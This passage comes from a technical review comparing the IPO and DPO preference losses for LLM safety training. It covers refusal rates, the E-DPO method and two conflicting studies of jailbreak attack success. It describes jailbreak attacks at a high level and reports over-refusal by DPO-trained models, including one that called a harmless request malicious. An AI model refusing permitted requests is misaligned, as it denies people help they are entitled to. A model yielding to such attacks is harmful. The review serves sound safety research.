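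In the last row, preferred responses also lost probability, yet filtering the data raised refusal rates, and by more than the extra likelihood term did. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. A falling log-probability is a warning sign, but only checking the model's own responses can show whether the model has become less safe.

A smaller experiment with one-word answers shows the effect of IPO more directly. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 at the worst point, and "Yes" and "Sure" were among the words that became more likely. In Gemma-2B, the same training lowered the probability of "No" only from 0.62 to 0.59. Several of the drops were smaller with IPO than with DPO, but Razin and colleagues had to train IPO at a tenth of DPO's learning rate because it was unstable at higher rates. The smaller drops may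 therefore reflect slower training.

### Pairs and prompts outside the derivation

IPO's derivation assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, μ. Hu and colleagues take μ to be the reference model and state that the loss matches IPO's objective provided developers collect the data this way. Many safety datasets break this assumption. In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' dataset, for example, the preferred and rejected responses came from different models.

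With such data, the loss on each pair is still lowest at the target gap, but the proof that this minimum maximises a win rate no longer applies. The data also confound safety with authorship. If one model wrote every refusal and another wrote every harmful answer, training can lower the loss as much by changing the tuned model's writing style as by making it less willing to help with harm.

The reference model may also be extremely unlikely to produce the preferred response. If it gives each token of a 100-token refusal from another model a probability of 0.3, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−52. Raising its log-probability by 5 would bring that to about 10^−50, and the model would still never write it. Training on this pair helps only if it also makes other refusals more likely, which often happens because a model uses the same parameters for every response. In the experiments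 of Razin and colleagues, the human-labelled pairs also came from other models, and they were among the safest to train on. The method can therefore still work when the assumption fails, although the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee is weaker still for new prompts, because the loss is an average over the prompts in the dataset and places no direct constraint on any other prompt. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. A jailbreak keeps the concept and changes the query, so the model receives a different input for the same request. The log-ratio gap on that input could be 5, zero or negative, depending on what the model learned from the training prompts.

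### A reference model that complies

Su and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is part of the problem on harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can make harmful answers rarer but does not remove them, and the penalty then keeps the safety-tuned model close to a distribution that still contains them.

IPO's optimal policy is π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/τ ) / Z, where g(y) is the response's win rate. Because g lies between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least e^(−1/τ) of its reference probability, or about 1/22,000 at τ = 0.1. Adding more preference labels cannot lower a harmful response's probability below this floor at the optimum.

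Su and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the chance that an attacker can jailbreak a model. They treat the model's output as a distribution over whole answers, which the attacker can shift by a limited distance. An attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers passes a small threshold. The chance of success rises with the distance the attacker can shift the distribution and with the number of distinct harmful answers relative to safe ones. They conclude that the safe region is small because there are many ways to write a harmful answer and relatively few refusal templates.

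This theorem makes the strong assumptions that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that the attacker can always move the output towards them. It also measures the safe region by counting possible answers, so the bound weakens as safety training succeeds in concentrating the model's probability on very safe outputs. The theorem explains why complete protection is hard to prove, but it can't predict the attack success rate of a particular model.

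Their remedy, E-RLHF, changes the reference distribution. (The "E" stands for expanding the safe region.) For a harmful prompt x, they replace π_ref(y | x) in the KL penalty with π_ref(y | x_s), where x_s is the same prompt with a safety instruction in front. The best of the four instructions they tried was "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:". The model under training still sees the original prompt, and harmless prompts stay as they were. Putting the same change into DPO gives E-DPO, whose loss is −log σ(βh_s), where

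h_s = log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w | x_s) / π_ref(y_l | x_s) ).

According to Su and colleagues, this erases any harmful answer that the reference model never gives to x_s. But a language model gives nearly every string some probability, so in practice the change rarely erases harmful answers. It lowers their odds, which can still help a lot. If the instruction cuts the reference model's compliance from 90% to 50%, a gap of 5 leaves compliance at 0.7% instead of 5.7%. IPO could use h_s in the same way, but the published experiments cover only DPO.

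Those experiments began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning. The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo to identify the harmful prompts in the preference data. They measured the average ASR over 11 attacks, including the direct request, on HarmBench and on 100 prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of 10.

| Model | ASR on HarmBench | ASR on AdvBench | MT-Bench |
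|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

E-DPO had a lower attack success rate than DPO for every attack on HarmBench, and a lower or equal rate on AdvBench. The improvement was modest, and the E-DPO model still complied with 23.5% of HarmBench's direct requests. TAP, an attack in which a second model searches for a working prompt, succeeded 51% of the time.

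The results depended heavily on the choice of instruction, and the table shows those for the best of the four. With the worst, the HarmBench average was 41.9%, almost the same as DPO's, and the AdvBench average was slightly higher than DPO's. The team compared the instructions on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which probably makes the best instruction look more effective than it is. When they put the instruction before every prompt given to the reference model, including harmless ones, ASR was higher than with plain DPO in seven of eight comparisons, so the benefit depends on identifying the harmful prompts first. The team did not report over-refusal, and MT-Bench is not designed to detect it.

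The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Such tests show whether compliance has become less likely than refusal, but not whether rare harmful answers have disappeared. The results support using a safer reference distribution but do not confirm the theory that motivated it.

### What DPO and RLHF share

The five problems do not affect the three methods equally.

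| Problem | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The objective limits the change in odds | No, when all labels agree | Yes, if rewards are finite |
| The harmful response can stay more likely | Yes, in practice | Yes, if its reward is not low enough |
| Probability can move to an unlisted harmful response | Yes | Only if the reward model scores that response well |
| No guarantee on unfamiliar prompts | Yes | Yes |
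| The reference model preserves harmful answers | Yes, in practice | Yes |

In RLHF, the largest useful gap is the reward difference divided by the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward model scores refusals 2 points above harmful answers and the weight is 0.1, this limit is 20. RLHF's limit depends on the reward model's scores, whereas IPO's limit depends only on τ.

RLHF differs most clearly from IPO and DPO in how it handles displacement. If an RLHF model shifts towards the second phishing email, it will write that email during training, and the reward model can give it a low score. IPO and DPO are offline methods, so they don't train on the model's new outputs and can't penalise the email this way. RLHF loses this advantage if the reward model doesn't score the email as harmful.

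### Smaller τ, safer starting points and extra terms

The easiest reply for a defender of IPO is that τ can be lowered. Reducing compliance from 90% to 1% takes a gap of 6.8 (τ = 0.074), and reducing it from 99.9% to 1% takes a gap of 11.5 (τ = 0.043). Neither value of τ is extreme, so the limit on the change in odds is largely a matter of tuning. Lowering τ also corrects the order of more pairs.

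Lowering τ has drawbacks. At τ = 0.01, the limit on the change in log-odds between any two responses is 100, which is too loose to be reassuring. If the training data also include ordinary requests, the weaker regularisation applies to them as well. In a DPO experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model's win rate rose early in training but fell once the model had moved far from the reference model, even as it ranked more pairs correctly. A lower τ also doesn't prevent displacement, which occurred in the IPO runs of Razin and colleagues even though the target gap was already 50.

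The same gap leaves less compliance when the starting model is safer. If the reference model already refuses 90% of direct requests, a gap of 5 cuts compliance from 10% to 0.07%. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and repeated rounds of training on fresh responses. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the gaps add up, so two rounds at 5 can give a total of 10. Each round also loosens the limit relative to the original model. When developers sample a pair of responses from a model that usually refuses, both tend to be refusals, which is how the displacement in the refusal experiment arose. Developers who train this way need to discard such pairs or find a harmful response for each refusal.

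An extra likelihood term addresses displacement more directly, by rewarding the model for raising the probability of the preferred response. In the IPO runs, it made that response's log-probability rise instead of fall for both models, but it needed a weight of 1,000, compared with 0.1 to 1 for DPO. IPO needed the larger weight because its loss is much steeper. Its initial slope is −100 at τ = 0.01, compared with −0.05 for DPO at β = 0.1. Once the extra term is strong enough to matter, the combined loss has a different minimum, and IPO's guarantee no longer applies to it.

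None of these changes constrains the model's behaviour on a disguised request that looks unlike the training prompts. To cover those requests, developers have to add attacks to the training data, which they can do with IPO, DPO or RLHF.

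## Enough or too weak: two studies that rank IPO at opposite ends

In theory, IPO's effect on refusals depends on τ, the safety pairs and the reference model. Two studies have measured that effect, and their results conflict. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, found that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded after IPO training. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that IPO was the weakest of four preference losses at stopping harmful answers, even when the requests were not disguised.

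### The same source of safety pairs

Both teams took their pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, each labelled safe or unsafe.

Developers can turn these entries into preference pairs in more than one way. A pair with one safe and one unsafe response teaches the model to prefer safe answers, whereas a pair with two unsafe responses only teaches it to give a milder harmful answer. Alami and colleagues filtered the dataset down to 47,077 pairs in which the preferred response is "more harmless" than the rejected one, so some pairs may contain two safe responses or two harmful ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a smaller release with about 27,000 entries and built their pairs from the safe and unsafe labels.

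### Falcon 11B: almost every attack fails

Alami and colleagues trained Falcon 11B, a 2024 model developed by their own employer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Their reference model was a version fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of general conversations. From it they trained eleven models, each with a different preference loss. They invented none of the losses, so they had no obvious reason to favour one.

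They tested every model on ALERT, a benchmark with about 14,000 plain prompts in six categories of harm and another 31,000 prompts that use attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, judged the responses. On the plain prompts, IPO raised the share of safe responses from 64.42% to 99.87%, the highest of all eleven losses. The reference model did worst on requests for help with planning crimes, where 47.41% of its responses were safe. IPO raised that to 99.82%.

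The attacks came in four types. Some added misleading text before or after the request, and others altered its words or spelling. The benchmark's "jailbreaking" category covers only prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. The table gives the ASR for each type. Robust DPO is a variant of DPO that allows for some wrong labels, and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) is the loss the team recommended.

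| Attack type | Reference model | DPO | Robust DPO | IPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | 46.51% | 0.70% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 5.92% |
| Added prefix | 50.48% | 0.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.33% |
| Altered words | 30.08% | 0.51% | 0.15% | 0.11% | 1.58% |
| Jailbreaking | 61.49% | 3.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 5.82% |
| All attacks | 45.60% | 1.04% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 3.47% |

The jailbreaking row is the best evidence for IPO. These prompts worked on the reference model more often than any other type. They got past the DPO model about once in 33 attempts, but the IPO model only about once in 10,000. IPO's derivation gives no guarantee for disguised requests, but in this experiment the training carried over to them.

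Some differences between losses are too small to matter. IPO's ASR of 0.07% on 31,000 prompts is about 22 successful attacks, compared with about 320 for DPO and 19 for robust DPO. IPO's lead over DPO is substantial, but robust DPO did equally well. On the plain prompts, six of the losses scored between 99.81% and 99.87%, a spread of about eight prompts, so IPO's first place means only that it was among the best.

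The team also measured toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 1. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt in four sets of 1,200. In half of the tests, they used a system prompt to tell the model to be toxic. On non-toxic prompts with that instruction, the reference model's most toxic response out of 25 scored 0.88 on average, and its responses averaged 0.29 overall. With the toxic instruction, the IPO and robust DPO models scored no more than 0.25 and 0.07 on these two measures, the best results of any loss.

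Taking the worst of 25 responses helps catch rare failures. But insults are a different kind of failure from instructions for a crime, and the team didn't report a worst-of-25 result for the ALERT prompts.

### What the safety gain cost on Falcon 11B

Alami and colleagues warn that safety training reduced general ability, particularly in mathematics. They measured general ability with six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The others cover mixed reasoning (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), multi-step puzzles (MuSR) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

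| Test | Reference model | DPO | IPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 38.7% | 37.3% | 27.4% | 37.1% |
| BBH | 42.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% | 43.5% |
| GPQA | 28.6% | 29.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| MATH | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| MuSR | 42.5% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 44.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.3% | 26.0% | 26.1% | 26.2% |

IPO more than halved the MATH score, but the reference model could solve hardly any of the problems, so the drop is weak evidence of lost mathematical ability. The 11.3-point fall on IFEval is more worrying. It left IPO with the lowest score of any loss function listed, whereas robust DPO kept the reference model's score of 38.7% with a safety record almost identical to IPO's.

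The team recommended NCA for its balance of safety and general performance. It beat the reference model on five of the six tests. NCA's loss includes separate terms for the probability of each response, whereas IPO's depends only on the gap between them. But NCA's ASR of 3.47% amounts to nearly 1,100 successful attacks, about 50 times as many as IPO's. A developer who cared mainly about resisting attacks would have more reason to choose robust DPO, which gave up neither safety nor instruction-following.

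The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't test for over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get perfect scores on ALERT and the toxicity tests, and the general tests might not reveal the problem either. Four of the six are multiple-choice tests, which the leaderboard scores from the probability that a model gives each option, so a model can do well on them without writing an answer. IFEval does require written answers, and IPO lost most on that test. The published scores don't show whether the IPO model refused harmless instructions or its writing deteriorated in some other way.

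Falcon 11B is also an older model, and nearly half of the attacks succeeded against it before safety training. The study shows how much IPO can improve a model with little protection, but not how much it would add to one that already resists most of these prompts. Within those limits, the study supports the view that ordinary preference training can be enough to stop a large set of ready-made attacks.

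### Eight base models: IPO removes a third of harmful answers

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested IPO on eight open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. They started from base versions, which have had no instruction or safety training, so that the developers' tuning wouldn't affect the comparison. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They then trained copies of each fine-tuned model with IPO, DPO, SafeDPO (a version of DPO that uses the safety labels) and their own method, Suan.

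The safety tests used 450 requests from HarmBench, about 500 from AdvBench, 540 from SORRY-Bench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. The over-refusal tests used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 100 from XSTest and 1,320 from OR-Bench. A judge model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on three further sets. The figures below are means over the eight models, calculated from the paper's tables.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning only | IPO | DPO | Suan |
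|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench | 39.6% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| ASR, AdvBench | 42.6% | 22.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| ASR, MaliciousInstruct | 45.7% | 25.4% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 39.3% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 1.9% | 4.0% | 31.7% | 4.0% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.2% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 7.4% |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Helpfulness, MT-Bench | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
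| Helpfulness, Arena-Hard | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

IPO removed about a third of the harmful answers on HarmBench, while DPO removed seven in eight. IPO did far better with Falcon 11B on ALERT's plain prompts, where it cut the odds of an unsafe answer more than 400-fold. On HarmBench, it cut the average odds by a factor of 1.8, even though the models started from a similar rate of unsafe answers.

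DPO's low ASR came with frequent over-refusal. DPO training led to refusals on nearly a third of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 4% for IPO. When one prompt asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO-trained Mistral model called the request malicious and illegal. On these figures alone, IPO could simply be trading some safety for less over-refusal.

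The results for Suan weaken that defence. Suan's over-refusal rates were almost the same as IPO's, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher, and its ASR on HarmBench was less than half of IPO's. This is the study's best argument for calling IPO too weak, because IPO, as trained here, was less safe with no compensating benefit on these measures.

Suan's design also suggests a reason. IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, however strongly the reference model favours the harmful response. Suan's loss depends on the trained model's own odds. For one pair it is

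−log σ( log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) + m ) + β · [ log cosh( u(y_w)/2 ) + log cosh( u(y_l)/2 ) ],

where u(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Cherednichenko and Klypa set the margin m to 1 and the weight β to 0.1. (They write τ for this margin and κ for IPO's τ.) The term before the plus sign pushes hard when the model favours the harmful response and eases off once it clearly favours the safe one. With m = 1, the push has a strength of 0.95 on a pair that the model gets wrong by 4 in log-odds, and 0.007 on a pair that it gets right by the same amount. IPO begins with an equal push on both pairs, because h is zero on each. The log cosh terms grow as the probability of either response moves away from its value under the reference model, which discourages the model from making both responses less likely.

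### Large differences between models

The averages hide a wide spread. The next table orders the models by their HarmBench ASR after IPO training.

| Model | HarmBench ASR, before | HarmBench ASR, IPO | HarmBench ASR, DPO | OR-Bench over-refusal, IPO | OR-Bench over-refusal, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 9.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-12B | 37.9% | 19.2% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 45.4% |
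| Yi-1.5-9B | 40.2% | 22.5% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 35.6% | 28.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 36.7% | 30.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 32.4% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 41.3% | 33.1% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 29.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44.1% | 34.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 31.5% |

On Llama-3.1, IPO came close to Suan, whose ASR was 8.2%, and over-refused slightly less (2.5% against 3.6%), so IPO can work well in this set-up. On OLMo-3, however, more than a third of the requests still produced harmful answers. IPO also did poorly on Falcon3-7B, which comes from the same institute as Falcon 11B, so the Falcon family as a whole doesn't respond especially well to IPO.

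The good result on Llama came with less useful and less varied answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran seven of the models on NoveltyBench, which asks for several answers to the same prompt and scores how varied and useful they are. The IPO-trained Llama scored 1.40 for usefulness and Mistral 1.74, while the other five IPO-trained models scored between 4.74 and 4.94. Llama and Mistral also gave the least varied answers. IPO reduced the HarmBench ASR most on these same two models, which suggests that training changed them more in general and didn't only make them safer. Their AlpacaEval scores, about 4.3 for both, don't show the drop.

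IPO only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. The mean was 58.3% after IPO, compared with 59.0% before preference training, 57.7% for Suan and 54.6% for DPO. This result and the over-refusal rates make IPO a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to change a model as little as possible, but a poor one for a developer who needs reliable refusals, at least at the setting used here.

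### How much weight the Suan results can bear

That setting is the main problem with the comparison. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran the baselines at the default settings from their original publications. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small bandit problems with several values of τ, so their paper offers no obvious default for a language model. *Suan* doesn't state which value it used.

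The team did tune their own method, comparing five values of Suan's margin on Llama-3.1 with AlpacaEval, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, which are also used in the final comparison. The choice made little difference, with the ASR on MaliciousInstruct ranging from 9.8% to 12.3%, so Suan probably gained little from this tuning. They then varied the regularisation strength for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO, but not for IPO. The study therefore shows that IPO was weak at one setting, but not how well it would do if tuned.

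Cherednichenko and Klypa also used HarmBench's prompts without its attack methods, leaving jailbreaks to future work. IPO's record on these plain requests gives little reason to expect it to do well under attack, but they did not measure this. They did sample responses at random instead of using greedy decoding, so the rates include some of the less likely harmful answers.

A side experiment lowers confidence in the paper's numbers. The team also trained the models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and reported lower AlpacaEval scores than with PKU-SafeRLHF. Each new score equals the old one multiplied by a constant, to within rounding: 0.90 for all eight IPO models, 0.88 for DPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs wouldn't normally produce such a regular pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it, so these scores can't be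 used to compare the two datasets. The pattern is also a good reason for another team to repeat the safety results, though it doesn't show they are wrong. Cherednichenko and Klypa have released their code and data, which should make that easier.

### Other studies that could break the tie

Few other safety studies include IPO, and none of those below cleanly tests these two results. *SimPER* (2025) has an IPO baseline and a safety task based on Anthropic's comparisons, in which GPT-4 decides which of two responses is "more helpful and harmless". A model could therefore win by being more helpful without refusing any more often.

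*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also has an IPO version, but it trains the model on fresh responses to prompts from an attacking model that learns at the same time. Its results therefore depend on the attacks and the fresh responses as well as the IPO loss.

Some newer work on the same data leaves IPO out. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on part of PKU-SafeRLHF and tests against two real jailbreak methods, GCG and PAIR, which is closer to the kind of test needed to settle the dispute. Its baselines are DPO, SafeDPO, CPO and SimPO.

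*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) didn't test IPO, but it helps put the Falcon results in context because it used PKU-SafeRLHF for training and Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge, as Alami and colleagues did. After DPO training, only 45.2% of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's responses were safe, compared with 99.30% for Falcon 11B on ALERT. A modified method that concentrates on the opening words of each response raised Mistral's figure to 82.1%. The test prompts and the models differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they show that the dataset and the judge don't determine the outcome by themselves, and that training on PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't routinely produce a near-perfect score.

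### Differences in design

The two main studies differ in nearly every choice apart from the source of their pairs.

| Feature | Falcon 11B study | Suan study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, from 2024 | Eight, from several developers |
| Reference model | Falcon 11B fine-tuned on UltraChat | Base models fine-tuned on Alpaca |
| Training data | 47,077 pairs | About 27,000 entries |
| IPO's τ | Not reported | "Default", with no value given |
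| Training method | Not described | One pass, training small added layers on compressed models |
| Plain harmful prompts | About 14,000 | About 1,600, from four benchmarks |
| Attacks | 31,000 ready-made prompts | None |
| Judge of harmful responses | Llama Guard 3 8B | Not named |
| Over-refusal | Not measured | XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Other tests | Toxicity and six ability tests | Helpfulness, knowledge and variety |
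| Own method in the comparison | No | Yes |
| Safer on harmful prompts | IPO | DPO |

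## Why the studies disagree: the size of the target gap

Alami and colleagues found IPO safer than DPO, while Cherednichenko and Klypa found it much weaker. A different starting model or judge would affect both losses, so neither readily explains why the order reversed. The size of the target gap could explain it, because only IPO has one. That size depends on τ and on whether the training software sums or averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Neither paper reports which of these its software did.

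### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The published IPO loss uses h = u(y_w) − u(y_l), where u(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) is the change that training has made to that sum. The averaged version first divides each change by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

h̄ = u(y_w)/|y_w| − u(y_l)/|y_l|,

and then trains h̄ towards 1/(2τ).

Suppose τ = 0.1, so the target gap is 5, and both responses have 100 tokens. If the loss sums the tokens' log-probabilities, the gap is 5 over the whole response, or 0.05 per token, which multiplies the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's by about 148. If the loss averages them, the gap is 5 per token, or 500 over the whole response, which multiplies the same ratio by about 10^217.

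Training would rarely get as far as 500. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of the preferred response changed by tens, not hundreds. So it also matters how hard each loss is still pushing at a gap that a real run might reach, such as 50:

| Loss, with τ or β at 0.1 | Target gap over 100 tokens | Push at a gap of 50, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, summed | 5 | Reversed |
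| DPO | None | 1.3% |
| IPO, averaged | 500 | 90% |

Summed IPO limits the gap most, followed by DPO and then averaged IPO. DPO's push weakens as the gap grows, but averaged IPO's stays almost as strong as it was at the start, as if the loss had no target. Averaged IPO's push on each token starts out 100 times weaker than summed IPO's because the average divides by the length, but common optimisers rescale their updates, which removes much of that difference.

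A large per-token target also makes averaged IPO widen the gap mostly by suppressing the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the tokens of a refusal an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.3. Since no probability can exceed 1, training can raise the refusal's log-probability by at most 1.2 per token. The other 3.8 of a target of 5 has to come from making the harmful answer less likely. If that answer has 200 tokens, its log-probability must fall by about 760, and the loss doesn't control which responses gain the probability it loses.

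Averaging changes the guarantee too. Averaged IPO is ordinary IPO applied to a rescaled model π̄, where π̄(y) is π(y)^(1/|y|) divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference model is rescaled in the same way. The limit of 1/τ on changes in log-odds holds for π̄, but the model generates text from π. For two 100-token responses at τ = 0.1, the limit on changes in π's log-odds is 1,000 instead of 10.

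There is still a practical case for averaging, which requires the same change per token at any length. With sums, a gap of 5 requires a change of 0.25 per token in a pair of 20-token responses but only 0.01 in a pair of 500-token ones. Developers can't convert one version into the other by rescaling τ unless all their responses have the same length.

### What Hugging Face's library does

Many researchers train with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Version 0.7.5 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*) added an IPO loss. In the release notes for version 0.7.11 (*DPO important fixes*), the developers reported that they had corrected problems with that loss and now got consistent results, but they didn't describe the problems.

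Rasul, Beeching and colleagues (2024) compared preference losses for Hugging Face in *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*. They explained that Hugging Face's TRL library had summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens in the IPO loss, and that they changed the code to average them after consulting IPO's inventors. A later edition of TRL's manual, *DPO Trainer*, describes the IPO loss as averaged "as per the paper" and DPO's as summed. However, the formula in the IPO paper contains the probabilities of whole responses, and the paper's bandit experiments had no tokens to average over. A researcher who coded the loss from the formula would therefore sum the log-probabilities, while one who used TRL after the fix would average them.

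The current edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer mentions averaging in its description of IPO. It sets β to 0.1 by default and states that β is τ for IPO. Anyone who switches the loss from DPO to IPO without changing the other settings therefore gets a target gap of 5, and has to read the code to learn whether that means 5 per response or 5 per token.

Rasul and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a loss that can learn from single responses labelled good or bad. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models at values of β from 0.01 to 0.9 and scored them on MT-Bench. After the correction, IPO did about as well as DPO and better than KTO. One of the two models, Zephyr, scored best at β = 0.01 with all three losses. For averaged IPO, this β sets a target gap of 50 per token, which an ordinary run would almost certainly never reach, so IPO's best result on that model probably came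 from a setting where the target had no effect.

This comparison measured helpfulness, not refusals, but it shows that changing how the code handled response length was enough to alter how IPO performed relative to other losses.

### Does the gap explain the two safety results?

Both safety papers print the formula with whole-response probabilities, but authors often copy a formula from the original paper whatever their software does.

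Indirect evidence suggests that Alami and colleagues used averages. Nine of their eleven losses appear in TRL's menu, and their names "NCA Pair" and "AOT_pair" closely match the library's option names. AOT, a loss based on optimal transport, dates from June 2024, several months after TRL's correction, so if the team used TRL's own version of these losses, its IPO loss was averaged. At the default τ, IPO would then have pushed much harder than DPO late in training, which would fit both its lower attack success rate and its large drop on IFEval, the test of instruction-following.

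The size of the effect also fits this explanation. IPO cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of about e^6 on ALERT's plain prompts and e^7 on its attacks. In the simple case where every response either refuses or complies, a summed target of 5 would cut those odds by a factor of e^5. But the decoding method could also explain the size of the effect. If the team used greedy decoding, even a modest shift in probabilities could turn nearly every harmful answer into a refusal, and the paper doesn't describe how the team generated the ALERT responses.

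Cherednichenko and Klypa's results look like the effect of a small target gap. The odds of a harmful answer on HarmBench fell by an average factor of 1.8, or about e^0.6. A summed target of 0.5 (τ = 1) would produce almost this result if it carried over fully to new requests, but so would a larger target that carried over poorly.

The case for a small gap has two weaknesses. First, Cherednichenko and Klypa arranged their data into prompts with chosen and rejected responses, the format that TRL expects, so they may have used that library too. If so, both studies averaged, and their targets could have differed only if τ did. Second, the same IPO settings cut the odds 1.3-fold on DeepSeek and 5.8-fold on Llama-3.1. The target was presumably the same for both models, so some of the variation must have another cause.

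Several other differences between the studies could matter:

- Starting model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and on UltraChat may have left the models with different habits of refusal. A model that already knows how to refuse needs a smaller push.
- Length of training. Cherednichenko and Klypa made one pass with eight pairs per update, or roughly 3,400 updates. Alami and colleagues don't report how long they trained, and TRL's current default is three passes.
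- Adapters. The small added layers that Cherednichenko and Klypa trained restrict how the model can change.
- Judge. The two studies' judges may draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

Each of these could raise or lower every attack success rate in a study, but none obviously favours IPO over DPO. The adapters, for example, can't by themselves explain IPO's weakness, because DPO was far safer with the same adapters.

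The learning rate is a more serious alternative explanation to the target gap, because the best rate differs between losses. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a peak rate of 2 × 10^−4 throughout. The current TRL manual suggests about 10^−5 for adapters, a twentieth of that. At a high rate, DPO may go far past its ideal stopping point, while summed IPO would return to its target or oscillate around it. This could produce DPO's frequent refusals and IPO's mild effect even if τ was reasonable.

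A difference in target gap is therefore a good hypothesis, but nobody has confirmed it. A direct test would take little compute. It would train copies of one model on the same pairs with DPO, summed IPO and averaged IPO, all at 0.1, and keep everything else fixed. If the hypothesis is right, summed IPO should be less safe than DPO, and averaged IPO should be safer. If both versions of IPO are safer than DPO, or both are less safe, something else explains the disagreement.

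### The shape of the loss and its strength

Even with sums throughout, setting τ and β to the same number doesn't make IPO and DPO equally strong. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes both as losses of the form f(βh), where f is convex. For DPO, f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). For IPO, f(z) = (z − 1)². SLiC belongs to the same family, with f(z) = max(0, 1 − z), which has zero gradient once z passes 1.

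Near the start of training, h is small and a quadratic approximates any smooth member of the family:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½ f″(0)β²h².

The middle term pushes h up, since f′(0) is negative, and the last term holds it back. The two balance at

h = −f′(0) / ( f″(0)β ).

For DPO, f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the balance is at h = 2/β. With β = 0.1, DPO starts out as if it had a target of 20, but its true optimum on a pair with one label is still infinite, because the approximation fails as h grows. Summed IPO has a target of 5 at τ = 0.1 and would need τ = 0.025 to match DPO's early behaviour. A study that sets both parameters to 0.1 and uses sums therefore compares a mild IPO with a stronger DPO.

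Tang and colleagues varied the strength, β, of each loss in a controlled experiment. They found that losses with different shapes reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, though the best β differed between losses. If this holds for refusals, much of the apparent difference between IPO and DPO in safety studies comes from settings and would disappear with tuning.

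Cherednichenko and Klypa's sweep over β on Llama-3.1 shows how much results can depend on one setting. At β = 0.01, DPO's answers deteriorated so badly that its attack success rate no longer measured safety, because a judge may well mark incoherent text as harmless. They also found that changing β didn't predictably control how far DPO or SafeDPO drifted from the reference model, whereas raising Suan's β steadily kept the model closer to it. They left IPO out of this sweep, although its inventors designed it to provide this kind of predictable control.

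### IPO still over-optimises

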